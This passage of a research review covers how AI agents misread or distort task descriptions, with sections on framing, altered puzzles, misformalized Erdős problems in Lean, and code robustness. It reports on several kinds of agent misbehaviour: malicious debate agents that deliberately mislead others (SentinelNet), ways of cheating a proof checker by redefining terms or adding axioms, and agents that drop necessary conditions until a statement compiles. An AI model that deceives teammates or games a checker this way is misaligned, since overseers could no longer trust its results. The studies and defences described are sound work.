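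However, average accuracy can stay steady even when many individual answers change. *perturber* (Tran, 2026) describes a library of 68 small edits, such as doubling a space or swapping "their" for "there". The paper evaluates the library rather than the models, but it previews some results on multiple-choice questions. Swapping commonly confused words changed about fifty of each model's answers but barely changed its accuracy, because newly wrong answers and newly right ones cancelled out.

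Tran also used a language model to judge whether the edits kept the meaning, and one of its verdicts looks wrong. It marked "What is the capital of France" as equivalent to an edited question that began "Why did the capital of France", though the two can hardly have the same answer. Some of the apparent inconsistency in such studies may therefore be a correct response to an edit that changed the question.

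Newer models are more reliable, but not completely reliable. In *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people. The questions came in groups of four, and the questions within a group differed in details such as names, the order of clauses or the layout of a picture. The five best models answered 96 to 98% correctly on a single try. When they had to answer all four questions in a group correctly four times each, their average success rate was 85.8%. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 93.4% on a single try and 73.7% under the stricter requirement.

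Much of this drop is expected because sixteen correct answers in a row are harder to get than one. Gemini 4 Carbon answered all four attempts at a single version of a question correctly 93.8% of the time. If its failures on the four versions were independent, it would get 0.938⁴, or 77.4%, of the groups completely right. It got 80.5%. A failure on one version therefore only weakly predicts a failure on another, so testing a single wording reveals little about which others will lead to errors.

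Different models tend to fail on the same version of a task. In one group of spatial puzzles, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same question. That question produced 78 failures in 108 attempts, while the other three produced 11 combined. Asking a second model to read a description may therefore not help if the wording is awkward for most models.

These results probably overstate the problem for task descriptions. The researchers kept only questions that at least one model had failed, and 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images. The nine best models got 83 to 97% of the text-only groups completely right. The four versions can also have different answers, so they aren't all paraphrases.

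### Framing a choice

Framing can shift a decision even when every fact stays the same. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) wrote 240 scenarios about health, money, careers and legal disputes. Each scenario gave either the chance of a good outcome or the chance of missing it, so an 80% chance of success became a 20% chance of not succeeding. Seven models then recommended an action by answering yes, no or uncertain.

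The answer changed in 32.4% of the pairs. The rate ranged from 21.6% for Qwen3-VL-235B to 63.3% for GPT-4o-mini, with GPT-5 at 33.4%. Direct reversals between yes and no were rare, at 0.6%. Most often, a model was uncertain about the positive wording and said no to the negative one. An agent that has to decide whether to go ahead may treat "uncertain" and "no" very differently.

Randomness explains only a small part of why models answer reworded questions differently. In a follow-up with three models, answers to the same wording differed in 7.1% of comparisons, while answers to opposite wordings differed in 34.3%. Stating both probabilities reduced differences between opposite wordings from 34.2% to 6.7%, about the level of random variation. Telling the models to work out the complementary probability themselves was less effective, reducing the differences only to 22.8%. Most of the scenarios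 had no single correct answer, so the experiment shows that the advice became more consistent but doesn't show whether it improved.

The direction of errors also matters, because errors in a consistent direction can accumulate along a chain of agents, while random errors may partly cancel out. *More or Less Wrong* (2025) uses number comparisons with correct answers to distinguish framing that pushes answers one way from general instability.

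People react to framing too. *Comparing the Framing Effect in Humans and LLMs on Naturally Occurring Texts* (Lior, Nacchace and Stanovsky, 2025) tests how eleven models and human readers respond to 1,000 real texts recast in a positive or negative light. Every model's responses shifted in broadly the same way as the human readers' did, with a correlation of at least 0.52. An agent that reacts to a framing may therefore be picking up something a human reader would also take from the text.

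In *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, Wang and Zhang (2026) found a much larger effect with a voting dilemma, although its two wordings are not quite equivalent. They ran each wording 20 times on each of 82 models. In the first, everyone who chooses A survives, and those who choose B die if fewer than half choose B. In the second, those who choose B die if more than half choose A, and everyone survives if more than half choose B. The share of responses that chose B rose from 4.3% with the first wording to 68.8% with the second.

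Wang and Zhang call the two versions logically equivalent, but the second doesn't cover an exact tie. It also leaves the reader to infer that choosing A is always safe, which the first version states. *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026) points out that different answers aren't evidence of failure if readers could legitimately interpret the two wordings differently. The result is still a useful warning for handoffs, because an orchestrator could easily leave out a fact that seems obvious from the rest of the description.

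### Changes that the agent overlooks

The opposite mistake is to treat a changed task as the familiar one. Ong (2026) shows in *Impact of Task Phrasing on Presumptions in Large Language Models* that wording can determine whether a model detects a change. In the usual prisoner's dilemma, two prisoners serve one year each if both cooperate and three years each if both defect. If only one defects, that prisoner goes free and the other serves five years. Ong swapped the labels, so that "defect" had the consequences of cooperating and vice versa. A model that normally cooperates should now choose "defect".

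The table shows how often each model made that switch in the first round of the altered game, with 20 runs per cell. In the neutral version, the two choices were called X and Y, and the players lost dollars instead of serving years in prison.

| Description of the altered game | GPT-4o, with reasoning (%) | GPT-4o, without (%) | Mistral Nemo, with reasoning (%) | Mistral Nemo, without (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
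| Names the prisoner's dilemma | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Omits the name, keeps "cooperate" and "defect" | 35 | 70 | 15 | 0 |
| Neutral labels | 100 | 70 | 75 | 90 |

When the description named the game, both models followed the usual advice to start by cooperating and ignored the new penalties. These are old models and the samples are small, but the result suggests that if an orchestrator describes an unusual task by naming the familiar one it resembles, the executor might pay less attention to the differences.

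Two larger studies from 2025 found the same habit in reasoning problems. *Recitation over Reasoning* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) collected 158 pairs of short Chinese problems that differ in one condition. In one pair, two cars start 300 km apart and drive at 60 and 70 km/h. They meet after about 2.3 hours if they drive towards each other, but never meet if they drive away from each other. On average, models scored 52 points lower on the changed problems. DeepSeek-R1, for example, fell from 86 to 23.

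The models might have assumed that the changed condition was a typo. To test this, the researchers told the models that the problems were correct and that they should take them literally. The instruction raised scores on the changed problems by only about 5 points on average. It also made some models too literal on the ordinary problems, where Gemini 2.0 Pro's score dropped from 82 to 44. Models sometimes refused to say whether a game was fair because the question had not defined fairness.

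*Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) examines how models explain away changes to well-known puzzles. One puzzle described a pair of permanently infertile rabbits, whose number stays the same. A reasoning model treated the infertility as temporary and calculated the Fibonacci sequence, the answer to the classic rabbit puzzle. In another case, a model treated the words "this is not a Tower of Hanoi problem" as a typo and solved the Tower of Hanoi.

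Models often recognized an altered condition but still got the problem wrong. On 34 altered competition problems, the reasoning model QwQ-32B recognized the stated conditions in 82% of its attempts, compared with 76% for the non-reasoning model Qwen2.5-32B. Among the attempts that recognized them, QwQ got 49% right and Qwen2.5 got 59%. The error margins overlap, so this is only weak evidence that reasoning made things worse. The results also suggest that asking the receiving agent to repeat its instructions could give false reassurance, since the agent may repeat a condition accurately and then override it.

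All these scores are outdated, because the models date from early 2025 or before, but the kind of change made to a problem still matters when testing newer models. *MATH-Perturb* (2025) distinguishes simple changes, such as new numbers, from hard ones that leave a problem looking almost the same but require a different method. A model that handles new numbers may still fail to notice that a problem now needs a different method.

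Models still made this mistake in 2026. Kelly and colleagues had a language model classify the wrong answers on their benchmark. It attributed 8% of them to the tested model solving a well-known puzzle instead of the altered one or accepting a false premise. These errors made up less than 1% of all 58,752 attempts, but only some of the questions had a familiar version, so the rate for those questions is probably much higher. People make this mistake too. When one question asked about an event that never happened, three of the four human testers named a real treaty.

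### Why training for stability can backfire

Training agents to give the same answer to different wordings risks making them miss real changes to the task. There is little direct evidence of how large this risk is, but a simple calculation shows why it exists.

Suppose an agent receives a description that looks like a familiar task with one odd detail. The detail may be a slip, or the user may have meant it. Let p be the probability that it is deliberate. Following the text is the better choice if

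p × (cost of missing a real change) > (1 − p) × (cost of taking a slip literally).

If 5% of the odd details in task descriptions are deliberate, the agent should follow the text only if missing a real change would do more than 19 times as much harm as taking a slip literally. Restoring the familiar version of the task can therefore be sensible when most oddities are slips. In a training set that contains only harmless edits, no odd detail is a deliberate change to the task, so nothing discourages an agent from restoring the familiar version every time.

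The edits in the two lines of research can look almost identical. Tran's library swaps one valid word for another and Yan and colleagues swap one valid phrase for another, but the model should ignore Tran's changes and act on Yan's.

The experiment with literal reading showed the same tension in reverse, since an instruction that made models somewhat better at noticing changes also made some of them worse at ordinary problems. Training on both paraphrase pairs, which require the same answer, and near-miss pairs, which require different answers, should reduce the conflict. The near-misses would have to be labeled correctly and resemble those that agents encounter in practice.

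### Believing a teammate

An agent in a team also has to decide how far to trust what other agents write. An executor may accept a claim from a planner that it would question from a user. A misleading premise can change a model's answer even without a planner. *FramingQA* (2026) adds slanted premises before neutral questions about law, medicine, finance and robotics. Across nine open models, high accuracy on each wording separately did not guarantee the same answers across wordings.

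*Learning "Partner-Aware" Collaborators in Multi-Party Collaboration* (Nath and Krishnaswamy, 2025) formally models the problem with a partner who makes suggestions and a collaborator who acts on the task. The state s is everything the two have written so far. At each turn, the partner makes a suggestion z based on s, and the collaborator chooses a response a based on s and z. Both messages then become part of the next state, and a reward measures progress on the task. The collaborator typically can't see what the partner is trying to achieve or how reliable it is.

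The example uses the Wason card task, a well-known reasoning test. Four cards show U, S, 8 and 9. The rule to test is that every card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Only a vowel paired with an odd number can break the rule. The U might have an odd number on its back, and the 9 might have a vowel, so the group needs to turn over both. The S and the 8 can't break the rule, because it doesn't restrict consonants and it allows an even number to go with any letter.

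The collaborator must test the rule that every card with a vowel has an even number, and it first plans to turn over only the U. Its partner then suggests also turning over the 8 to see if it has a vowel. A deferential collaborator chooses the U and the 8, while a better one rejects the 8 and works out that it needs the 9. The partner's suggestion would make sense for the converse rule, that every card with an even number has a vowel, so the partner has in effect replaced the task with a similar but different one.

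Nath and Krishnaswamy prove that standard training doesn't produce the best possible collaborator in this setting unless suggestions have a trivial influence or the reward already accounts for that influence perfectly. Standard training treats a suggestion like any other part of the context, so an agent can learn to follow suggestions without learning to judge whether they will help.

Their remedy compares the agent's response with what it would do if it knew that the suggestion was useless. They add a note to the prompt saying that the suggestion "will definitely not improve your performance", and call the resulting state s′. With π(a | s, z) as the probability that the agent gives response a, training maximizes

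expected reward − λ × D(π(a | s, z), π(a | s′, z)),

together with a standard penalty for moving too far from a reference model. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the two sets of probabilities differ, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The suggestion stays visible in both cases, so this is not quite the same as asking what the agent would do without it.

An agent could avoid the penalty by ignoring every suggestion. Only the task reward gives it a reason to use the helpful ones, so the penalty's weight relative to that reward matters. In the card task, a weight of 0.2 worked best. At 0.01, the agent was worse at telling helpful suggestions from misleading ones, and at 1.0 it put consistency ahead of solving the task.

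With a suitable weight, the training helped. An eight-billion-parameter Llama model trained this way scored 0.88 in 100 card-task conversations with GPT-4o, compared with 0.81 for ordinary reinforcement learning and 0.82 for the best alternative. In a second task, where agents used a balance scale to deduce the weights of blocks, it scored 14.1 on a combined measure of correctness and agreement, compared with 9.6 for the best alternative.

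It's unclear how much of the gain came from resisting bad suggestions and how much from using good ones better. The partner was also the same fixed model throughout. More importantly for handoffs, the collaborator could read the rule and check each suggestion against it. The executor that had to find the release year of a Lord Huron song had only the orchestrator's account of the task and nothing to check it against.

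### Scoring teammates' messages

Another defence is to give each agent a way to rate the others. Feng and Pan (2025) do this in *SentinelNet* for debates in which some participants deliberately mislead the rest. They trained a small model on more than 100,000 pairs of messages from simulated debates to score constructive messages higher than misleading ones. A second part of the training ties high scores to a factually correct reference answer, because a false argument can be persuasive.

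During a debate, each protected agent scores every message using the original question and a summary of the discussion. It then ignores the k lowest-scoring agents for the rest of the debate. Each agent keeps its own blacklist, so the defence doesn't depend on a central monitor.

The tests used eight agents, three of them malicious. Without an attack, the group's majority answer was right 97 to 98% of the time. After three rounds with the defence in place, accuracy was 90 to 94% against the kinds of attack used in training and 83 to 88% against three stronger kinds not used in training. Feng and Pan report close to 100% detection within two rounds, but 86 to 92% in their comparison with two other methods, which reached 68 to 79%.

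The scoring added about 5% to the running time, but the computation it requires grows with the square of the number of agents. It also wrongly flagged 8 to 13% of honest agents. Some false alarms are unavoidable with this method because every round produces k lowest scores, even if every agent is honest. Since the blacklist is permanent, one poor message can exclude an agent whose later contributions would have been useful.

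Deliberate and accidental rewording can look the same in a handoff and do the same harm, so a defender should check whether the text still matches the task rather than guess the sender's motives. Intent matters more when estimating how well a check works, because accidental rewording tends to follow a model's habits, and tests can show roughly how much of it a check will miss. An adversary can adapt to the check, which may then miss more than it did in tests.

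SentinelNet also relies on having several agents answer the same question, so that the group can continue without one of them. In a chain of handoffs, each agent may receive the task from only one other agent, and blacklisting that agent would stop the work. Also, if the task description had already drifted before the debate began, the scoring model would give high scores to agents that answered the wrong question well.

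## Mathematical problems with a missing or changed condition

Mathematics provides clear examples of agents giving good answers to the wrong question, because changing one word in a problem usually leaves something that still looks like a proper problem. That word may set the order of two quantifiers ("for every" and "there is"), make an inequality strict, state a hypothesis, or determine which definition applies.

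Euclid proved that for every whole number there is a larger prime. The statement "there is a prime larger than every whole number" uses nearly the same words but is false. Goldbach's conjecture, from 1742, is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, and it went unproved for more than 250 years. If "greater than 2" is changed to "at least 2", the conjecture is easy to disprove, because 2 is even and the smallest sum of two primes is 4.

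This disproof earns no partial credit because it doesn't settle Goldbach's question. Work on an altered statement counts only if it also settles the original. Removing a hypothesis makes a theorem stronger, so a proof of the new version also proves the original, but a counterexample to the new version may not disprove the original. If a hypothesis is added instead, a counterexample still disproves the original, but a proof may not prove it. If the task is to find an object with certain properties, dropping one makes the task easier.

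### Erdős problem 124

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed thousands of problems in papers and letters, and Thomas Bloom has collected many of them on a website since 2023. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, Erdős sometimes stated a problem ambiguously, so Bloom had to work out the most sensible version.

Problem 124 has two versions. Both start with different whole numbers d₁, ..., dᵣ, called bases here, which are all at least 3 and satisfy

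1/(d₁ − 1) + ... + 1/(dᵣ − 1) ≥ 1.

The bases 3, 4 and 7 qualify, because 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. The question is whether every sufficiently large whole number is a sum of powers of the bases, using each power of each base at most once. The versions differ in two details:

| | 1996 version | 1997 version |
|---|---|---|
| Powers allowed | From dᵏ upwards, for any fixed k ≥ 1 | From d⁰ = 1 upwards |
| Condition on common divisors | No number above 1 divides all the bases | None |

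The 1996 version needs its extra condition. Suppose the bases are the even numbers from 4 to 16. Subtracting 1 from each base and adding the reciprocals gives 1/3 + 1/5 + ... + 1/15, which is about 1.02. The 1996 version excludes the number 1, so every available power is even and no odd number is a sum of them. The 1997 version also allows a 1 for each base, which removes this obstacle.

Allowing 1 also makes the problem easy because of a result called Brown's criterion. It applies to a list of whole numbers in increasing order, with repeats allowed, that starts with 1. If each new term is at most one more than the sum of all the earlier terms, then every positive whole number is a sum of terms from the list, each used at most once. This works because if the earlier terms have total S and their sums cover every number from 0 to S, then adding a new term a to those sums gives every number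 from a to S + a. The two ranges leave no gap as long as a ≤ S + 1.

To apply this, put all the powers of all the bases in one list, and let N be the next term. For a base d, let dᵉ be its smallest power not yet used, so dᵉ ≥ N. The powers of d already used add up to

1 + d + ... + dᵉ⁻¹ = (dᵉ − 1)/(d − 1) ≥ (N − 1)/(d − 1).

Adding this up over all the bases gives at least (N − 1) × (1/(d₁ − 1) + ... + 1/(dᵣ − 1)), which is at least N − 1. So N is at most one more than the sum of the earlier terms, as Brown's criterion requires. This proves the 1997 version for every positive whole number, not just the large ones.

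The argument fails without the 1s. With bases 3, 4 and 7, the list would begin 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, so no sum of its terms could equal 1 or 2. Some larger numbers, such as 22, could not be made either. The terms 3, 4, 7 and 9 add up to 23, and there is no 1 to leave out. Using 16 would require making 6 from the other terms, which is impossible.

In November 2025, Boris Alexeev gave the problem to Aristotle, an AI system made by the company Harmonic. Aristotle proved the 1997 version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. On 30 November, the news reached a Lean users' forum in a thread called *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (Nguyễn, 2025). The mathematician Kevin Buzzard asked for someone familiar with the problem to confirm the statement "before everyone goes crazy". Within about two and a half hours, Bloom explained that the problem had two versions and Aristotle had solved the easier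 one.

The 1996 version comes from a paper by Burr, Erdős, Graham and Li, and the 1997 version from two problem collections by Erdős alone. Bloom speculated that Erdős had miswritten the problem in 1997. But he noted that the 1996 paper does not mention the easy argument, which is weak evidence that its authors had overlooked it. Leaving out the common-divisor condition also makes sense if 1 is allowed, so the easier version may have been deliberate.

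Later accounts disagree about where the mistake lay. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) calls it a misformalization, meaning the formal statement did not match the intended problem. However, Bloom confirmed that the Lean proof settled a question Erdős had asked in at least one source. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which describes Google DeepMind's collection of problems in Lean, reports that the formal statement contained an unintended extra hypothesis but Aristotle's proof did not use it. The difference that mattered was therefore already in Erdős's own texts.

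### Correct answers to unintended questions

*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, a Google DeepMind study by Feng, Trinh and colleagues from January 2026, shows that such mismatches are common. The researchers ran a research agent called Aletheia on all 700 problems that Bloom's site then listed as open. Aletheia's checking step passed 212 answers as potentially correct. Mathematicians found 12 of these too ambiguous to grade, for example because the question was open-ended.

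Of the 200 answers they did grade, 137 were fundamentally flawed and 63 were technically correct, but only 13 of those answered the question Erdős intended. Someone who checked only the mathematics would have counted almost five times too many successes. (For nine of the 13, the researchers also found an existing solution in the literature.)

The other 50 answers solved a different problem, often a trivial one. Feng and colleagues do not count the causes, but they say unstated conventions were the most common. For instance, a "convolution" of two functions f and g adds up products f(a)g(b), but the pairs (a, b) it includes depend on the field. The additive convolution at n uses pairs with a + b = n, and the Dirichlet convolution uses pairs with ab = n. If both functions always equal 1 and n is 6, the additive convolution over positive whole numbers is 5 and the Dirichlet convolution is 4.

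Bloom's site explains its conventions, but the researchers had not given Aletheia this information. This resembles a poor handoff, in which the one doing the task receives the question without the background needed to interpret it.

Other answers were to the wrong problem because the website had mistranscribed the problem or left out part of it. Comparing the website's version with the source paper could reveal these changes, but not an error in the paper itself, as in problem 75.

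Problem 75 asks for an infinite graph, which is a set of points with lines joining some of them. Its chromatic number, the fewest colours needed to give joined points different colours, must be ℵ₁, the smallest uncountable infinity. And for every ε > 0, any n of its points must include more than n^(1−ε) points with no lines between them, once n is large enough. The intended problem also requires the graph to have only ℵ₁ points, but the version on Bloom's site omitted this condition.

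Feng and colleagues report that Aletheia correctly solved the problem as written, using a 2020 theorem by Chris Lambie-Hanson. The theorem gives a graph that needs ℵ₁ colours, although any n of its points can be coloured with at most about log₂ log₂ n + 3. The most common colour among those n points therefore covers at least about n/(log₂ log₂ n + 3) of them, and points of the same colour have no lines between them. For large n, that number is more than n^(1−ε).

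Another DeepMind model worked on a stronger form of the problem that also lacked the condition. After the researchers repaired it, the model's proof used a graph with more than ℵ₁ points, which the intended problem rules out.

The website had accurately copied the problem from a 1995 paper in which Erdős omitted the condition, though he included it in two other papers. The researchers learned of the omission only when they consulted outside experts. The surprisingly easy proof of problem 124 was a warning sign, but there was no such sign for problem 75 because the altered version was still difficult enough to need a recent theorem.

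A misreading does less damage if someone notices it early. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes an initial AI proof that settled one version of the problem, though it was unclear whether that version was the intended one. GPT-5.2 Pro then produced a further response, which Aristotle turned into a formal proof on 6 January 2026, and the people following the problem came to regard it as fully solved.

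Most of these cases involve written sources that were wrong, incomplete or ambiguous, rather than a chain of agents rewording a problem for one another. Either way, the solver works from a description whose acceptance set differs from that of the intended problem, and the difference is not visible in the proof.

### What a proof checker guarantees

A Lean user writes a formal statement and then a proof of it. A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the rules of logic and a few accepted axioms. If the kernel accepts the proof, the formal statement is a theorem, unless the kernel has a bug.

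*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) uses an extra tool called Comparator to guard against cheating when testing AI systems on open Erdős problems. Comparator keeps a trusted copy of the formal statement and accepts a proof only if it proves exactly that statement. A system cannot pass by redefining a term so that the claim becomes trivial, adding an axiom that assumes the result, or leaving part of the proof blank.

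Let s0 be the problem in ordinary language and s1 its formal version. The checker can verify that a proof belongs to A(s1), but it cannot verify that A(s1) and A(s0) are the same because it has no access to s0. Access to s0 would not be enough, because ordinary language has no exact rules for deciding what the writer meant.

Lean's conventions can also change a problem that seems to have been translated word for word. Many operations in Lean return a value where mathematicians would leave them undefined. For natural numbers, 2 − 3 and division by zero both give 0.

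*Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a textbook statement that any nonempty set of real n × n matrices closed under products and inverses contains the identity matrix. An agent translated this almost literally into Lean, where the inverse of a non-invertible matrix is defined as the zero matrix. A set containing only the zero matrix therefore meets the conditions without containing the identity, which makes the formal statement false. One of the three human reviewers still gave the translation 10 out of 10, while the others gave it 5 and 2.

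### How often translation changes a problem

To measure this, Zhang and colleagues had AI systems translate 227 statements from university textbooks into Lean. They counted a translation as faithful if it compiled, meaning that Lean accepted it as well-formed, and if two language models both gave it at least 9 out of 10. Human reviewers checked samples of these judgments. The results for GPT-5.2 show what happens when an agent can see the compiler's error messages and try again:

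| Set-up | Compiled | Judged faithful | Compiled but rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt, no tools | 54 | 45 | 9 |
| Compiler feedback | 203 | 127 | 76 |
| Feedback, search and a drafting model | 198 | 131 | 67 |

Compiler feedback nearly tripled the number of faithful translations, but it also produced many more statements that compiled with the wrong meaning. An agent that revises a statement until the errors stop can remove a necessary condition that caused them. In one case, the agent's version of a condition on loops never used the loop, so the condition was always true.

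Human reviewers examined all 67 rejected translations in the last row and confirmed that 54 were wrong, so at least 27% of the statements that compiled did not match the textbook. Among runs with compiler feedback, the judges accepted 82.9% of results after one or two steps but only 11.5% after 19 to 24 steps. Some of this difference is probably because harder statements need more steps.

Newer models are much better at this. GPT-5.2 accepted translations of 83% of the statements from both GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each working with one attempt and no tools, compared with 21% for its own. It rejected 54 of the newer models' translations that compiled, but two other models, one of them Claude Opus 5.5 itself, reviewed these rejections and attributed only 4 to real translation errors. Nobody reviewed the accepted translations this way, so they may contain errors too. The textbooks are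 also publicly available, so the error rate could be higher on unfamiliar material.

Research problems can be harder to translate because their wording often relies on specialist knowledge. The *Formal Conjectures* collection has 7,559 formal statements, including supporting lemmas and tests, and its contributors have corrected 291 misformalizations:

| Cause | Number corrected |
|---|---|
| Misrepresented the source, such as by omitting a hypothesis | 140 |
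| Overlooked how Lean defines a type or operation | 103 |
| Missed an unstated convention | 23 |
| Copied a typo or similar slip from the source | 15 |
| Misused Lean's syntax, such as by misplacing brackets | 9 |
| Kept a mathematical error from the source | 1 |

One definition required all of a polynomial's coefficients to be odd. In Lean, a polynomial also has a zero coefficient for every power above its degree, and zero is even, so no polynomial could satisfy the definition.

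About 87% of the corrected errors arose in translation, whereas unstated conventions were the main cause in the Aletheia study. The two studies looked at different steps, and Aletheia was given problems in ordinary language, so it could not make errors in Lean types or brackets. The 291 corrections also include only errors that someone found, and unstated conventions may be harder to notice than misplaced brackets.

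A separate audit by Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on 13 versions of five Lean benchmarks, about 10,000 problems in all. The checks raised 4,833 warnings and found 398 defects that Lean could confirm. These numbers don't give an error rate, because many of the versions overlap and half of the confirmed defects came from one benchmark's use of axioms.

The audit showed that defects can raise or lower test scores. Two AI provers solved none of 20 problems that were impossible as written. After the researchers corrected the statements, one prover solved three of them and the other solved two. Statements that are too weak raise scores because they are easier to prove than the originals.

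Even auditors can misjudge whether a change matters. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe a linear algebra exercise whose Lean version omits the condition that a space is finite-dimensional. They call this condition essential, but the result also holds in infinite dimensions if one accepts the axiom of choice, which is among Lean's standard axioms. Omitting the condition therefore makes the theorem more general, and a proof would still cover the original exercise.

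### When a team of agents changes the theorem

Agents working together can also introduce these errors. In *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory*, a team of agents set out to prove a theorem about matrix-product states, which describe quantum systems arranged in a chain. Mathematicians can normalize such a state in either of two ways, but usually not in both at once. The agents assumed both, so they correctly proved a much narrower theorem. They then built many other results on that assumption, which made it one of the mistakes that took the most work to correct.

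The agents also replaced a claim about every finite chain length with one about what happens as the length grows without limit. Human reviewers caught these problems by reading the project's blueprint, a plan in ordinary mathematical language with links to the Lean code. In some places the Lean code was right but the blueprint had drifted over successive edits, so the reviewers could not fully rely on the blueprint.

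*LeanMarathon* (2026) describes similar drift in another project's blueprint, where most of the repairs corrected drift. One estimate was false because in some cases it reduced to 1 ≤ 0. Mistakes like this are easier to find, since the agents can't prove a false statement and have to ask why. They may have no difficulty proving a theorem that has an unnecessary extra assumption.

### How recent projects check their statements

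*Formal Conjectures* uses several methods to catch misformalizations. Reviewers who know both Lean and the relevant mathematics check each contribution. Contributors test new definitions by proving simple facts that should follow from them, and the collection now has 2,144 such tests. The team also regularly runs AI systems that try to prove or disprove the statements, and most of the proofs and disproofs they find expose misformalizations. If someone proves an open conjecture, a person checks that the formal statement was the right one.

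These methods still miss errors. An audit of one set of 100 statements after its release found that at least 14 were unfaithful. Seven were slightly different problems that were at least as hard, four were impossible to prove as written, and three were weaker than intended. A system could get credit for proving too little only on the last three. Half of the set was supporting statements and textbook problems, so the error rate for open conjectures may be different.

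For *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom took 50 of their 68 formal conjectures from that collection and translated the other 18 automatically. Bloom reviewed every automatic translation. Where a problem had several possible versions, he chose the one that best represented it.

Problem 741 shows why this can require judgment, because its answer depends on the meaning of "density". Density is roughly the share of whole numbers that belong to a set. It could mean the limit of that share over longer and longer ranges or, when there is no single limit, the highest or lowest value that the share keeps approaching. An earlier DeepMind system disproved the version with the limit and proved the version with the highest value. The version with the lowest value remained open.

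*OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) relied more on its choice of subject to avoid misformalizations. Its 492 conjectures concern integer sequences, which generally have simpler definitions than objects in other areas of mathematics. A DeepMind team had automatically translated the conjectures into formal statements, and Adamczewski did not recheck them. People had reviewed the 44 that DeepMind's system solved and found no misformalizations. That is encouraging, but if those 44 were a random sample, an error rate of up to about 7% would still be plausible.

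It also helps to write the formal statement before anyone has a proof. When a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a well-known problem in algebra, was announced, mathematicians checked it against the statement already in *Formal Conjectures*. OpenAI took the statement for its 2026 proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, from the same collection and changed only technical details such as notation. A prover can't adjust a statement fixed in advance to suit its proof, although any mistake already in the statement remains.

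## Programming tasks described imprecisely

A program does one definite thing with each input, so whoever writes it has to decide where ranges begin and end, how to order results, what to do about ties and errors, and which units to use. If the task description leaves any of this open, the agent has to choose, and the finished code doesn't show which choices came from the user.

Suppose a teacher wants a function that returns the three highest different scores in a class. An orchestrator shortens this to "return the top three scores", and an executor writes:

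```python
def top_three(scores):
    return sorted(scores, reverse=True)[:3]
```

For the scores 90, 85, 85 and 80, this returns 90, 85 and 85. The teacher wanted 90, 85 and 80, which requires replacing `scores` with `set(scores)` in the second line to remove duplicates. Both functions are reasonable readings of the shorter request, and both would pass a test that has no repeated scores.

The function also does things that neither description specified. It puts the highest score first, and if the class has only two scores, it returns both without reporting an error. Unstated units can cause similar trouble, because a delay of "30" is 30 seconds in Python's standard sleep function but 30 milliseconds in JavaScript's standard timer.

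### Searching for the smallest harmful change

In *Micro Operational Robustness of LLMs on Code Generation*, Paul, Zhu and Bayley (2026) look for the smallest change in wording that makes a model write a program that behaves differently. They start with a task description and the program a model writes for it, then replace up to five words in the description with words that have similar vectors in GloVe, which builds word vectors from how often words appear near one another.

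Next, they sort the reworded descriptions by distance from t and give them to the model one at a time, nearest first. After each attempt, a testing tool generates tests from both the new program and the original, then runs both programs on every test. The search stops at the first program that behaves differently from the original, usually after about 15 calls to the model.

The description that produced this program is the first failure, FF(t), and the one just before it is the last success, LS(t). For a set T of tasks, the two measures of robustness are the average distances to these descriptions:

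R° = (1/|T|) Σ ‖t, FF(t)‖ and R* = (1/|T|) Σ ‖t, LS(t)‖.

The method needs both because a description, unlike an image, can't be changed by a tiny amount, so there may be a gap between the last wording that works and the first that fails.

The researchers tested four models, all now old, on 900 Java tasks, using ten distance measures. Measured by the Euclidean distance between sentence vectors, the average first failure came at 0.53 for Gemini Pro 1.0, 0.51 for Codex, 0.41 for Falcon and 0.40 for Llama 2. A larger number means a more robust model. Gemini Pro ranked first on most of the ten measures, but its lead over all three other models was statistically significant on only one.

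Paul and colleagues conclude that replacing two or three words is enough, on average, to produce an incorrect program. That number depends on the order in which they searched the reworded descriptions. When they sorted the descriptions by how many words had changed, the first one to fail had 1.1 to 1.4 replaced words on average, so replacing one word was enough for many tasks.

Robustness fell as tasks became more complex. Complexity, measured as the number of independent paths through a reference solution, had a correlation of about −0.98 with the Euclidean version of R° for every model. Models were also less robust on multi-threading (programs that do several things at once), regular expressions and data structures than on arrays and strings.

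This is plausible, but the method may exaggerate it. A program with more branches has more places to differ from another program. The search also never runs the original wording twice, so it can't separate the effect of a new word from ordinary variation between runs. That variation is probably greater on hard tasks.

A more serious problem is that many of the "paraphrases" change or destroy the meaning. One task is to write a program "to replace a specified character with another character". Its rewordings include "replace a specified protagonist while another character", and the second-closest substitute for "write" is "read". Paul and colleagues deliberately keep such sentences because people also sometimes choose the wrong word. But a model then counts as fragile even when it responds correctly to the changed meaning, so the results mix inconsistency with faithful responses to a different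 task.

### Earlier studies

ReCode was the first benchmark for how well code-writing models handle small edits to their prompts. It includes more than 30 kinds of edit that preserve the prompt's meaning, such as renaming variables or reformatting the description. Its strictest score counts a task as solved only if the model solves it under each of several random edits. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), which reprints the study as a chapter, reports that models were most sensitive to changes in syntax.

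In *Code Roulette* (2026), Paleyes, Sendyka and colleagues tested how typos, synonyms and paraphrases in task descriptions affected the code written by four models from 2024 and early 2025. They scored the structural similarity between the resulting code and the original code from 0 to 1. Typos lowered similarity the most, to about 0.3 once 60% of the characters were wrong. Synonyms and paraphrases caused an initial drop and then a slow decline. The study did not check whether the programs worked, and two very different programs can both be correct.

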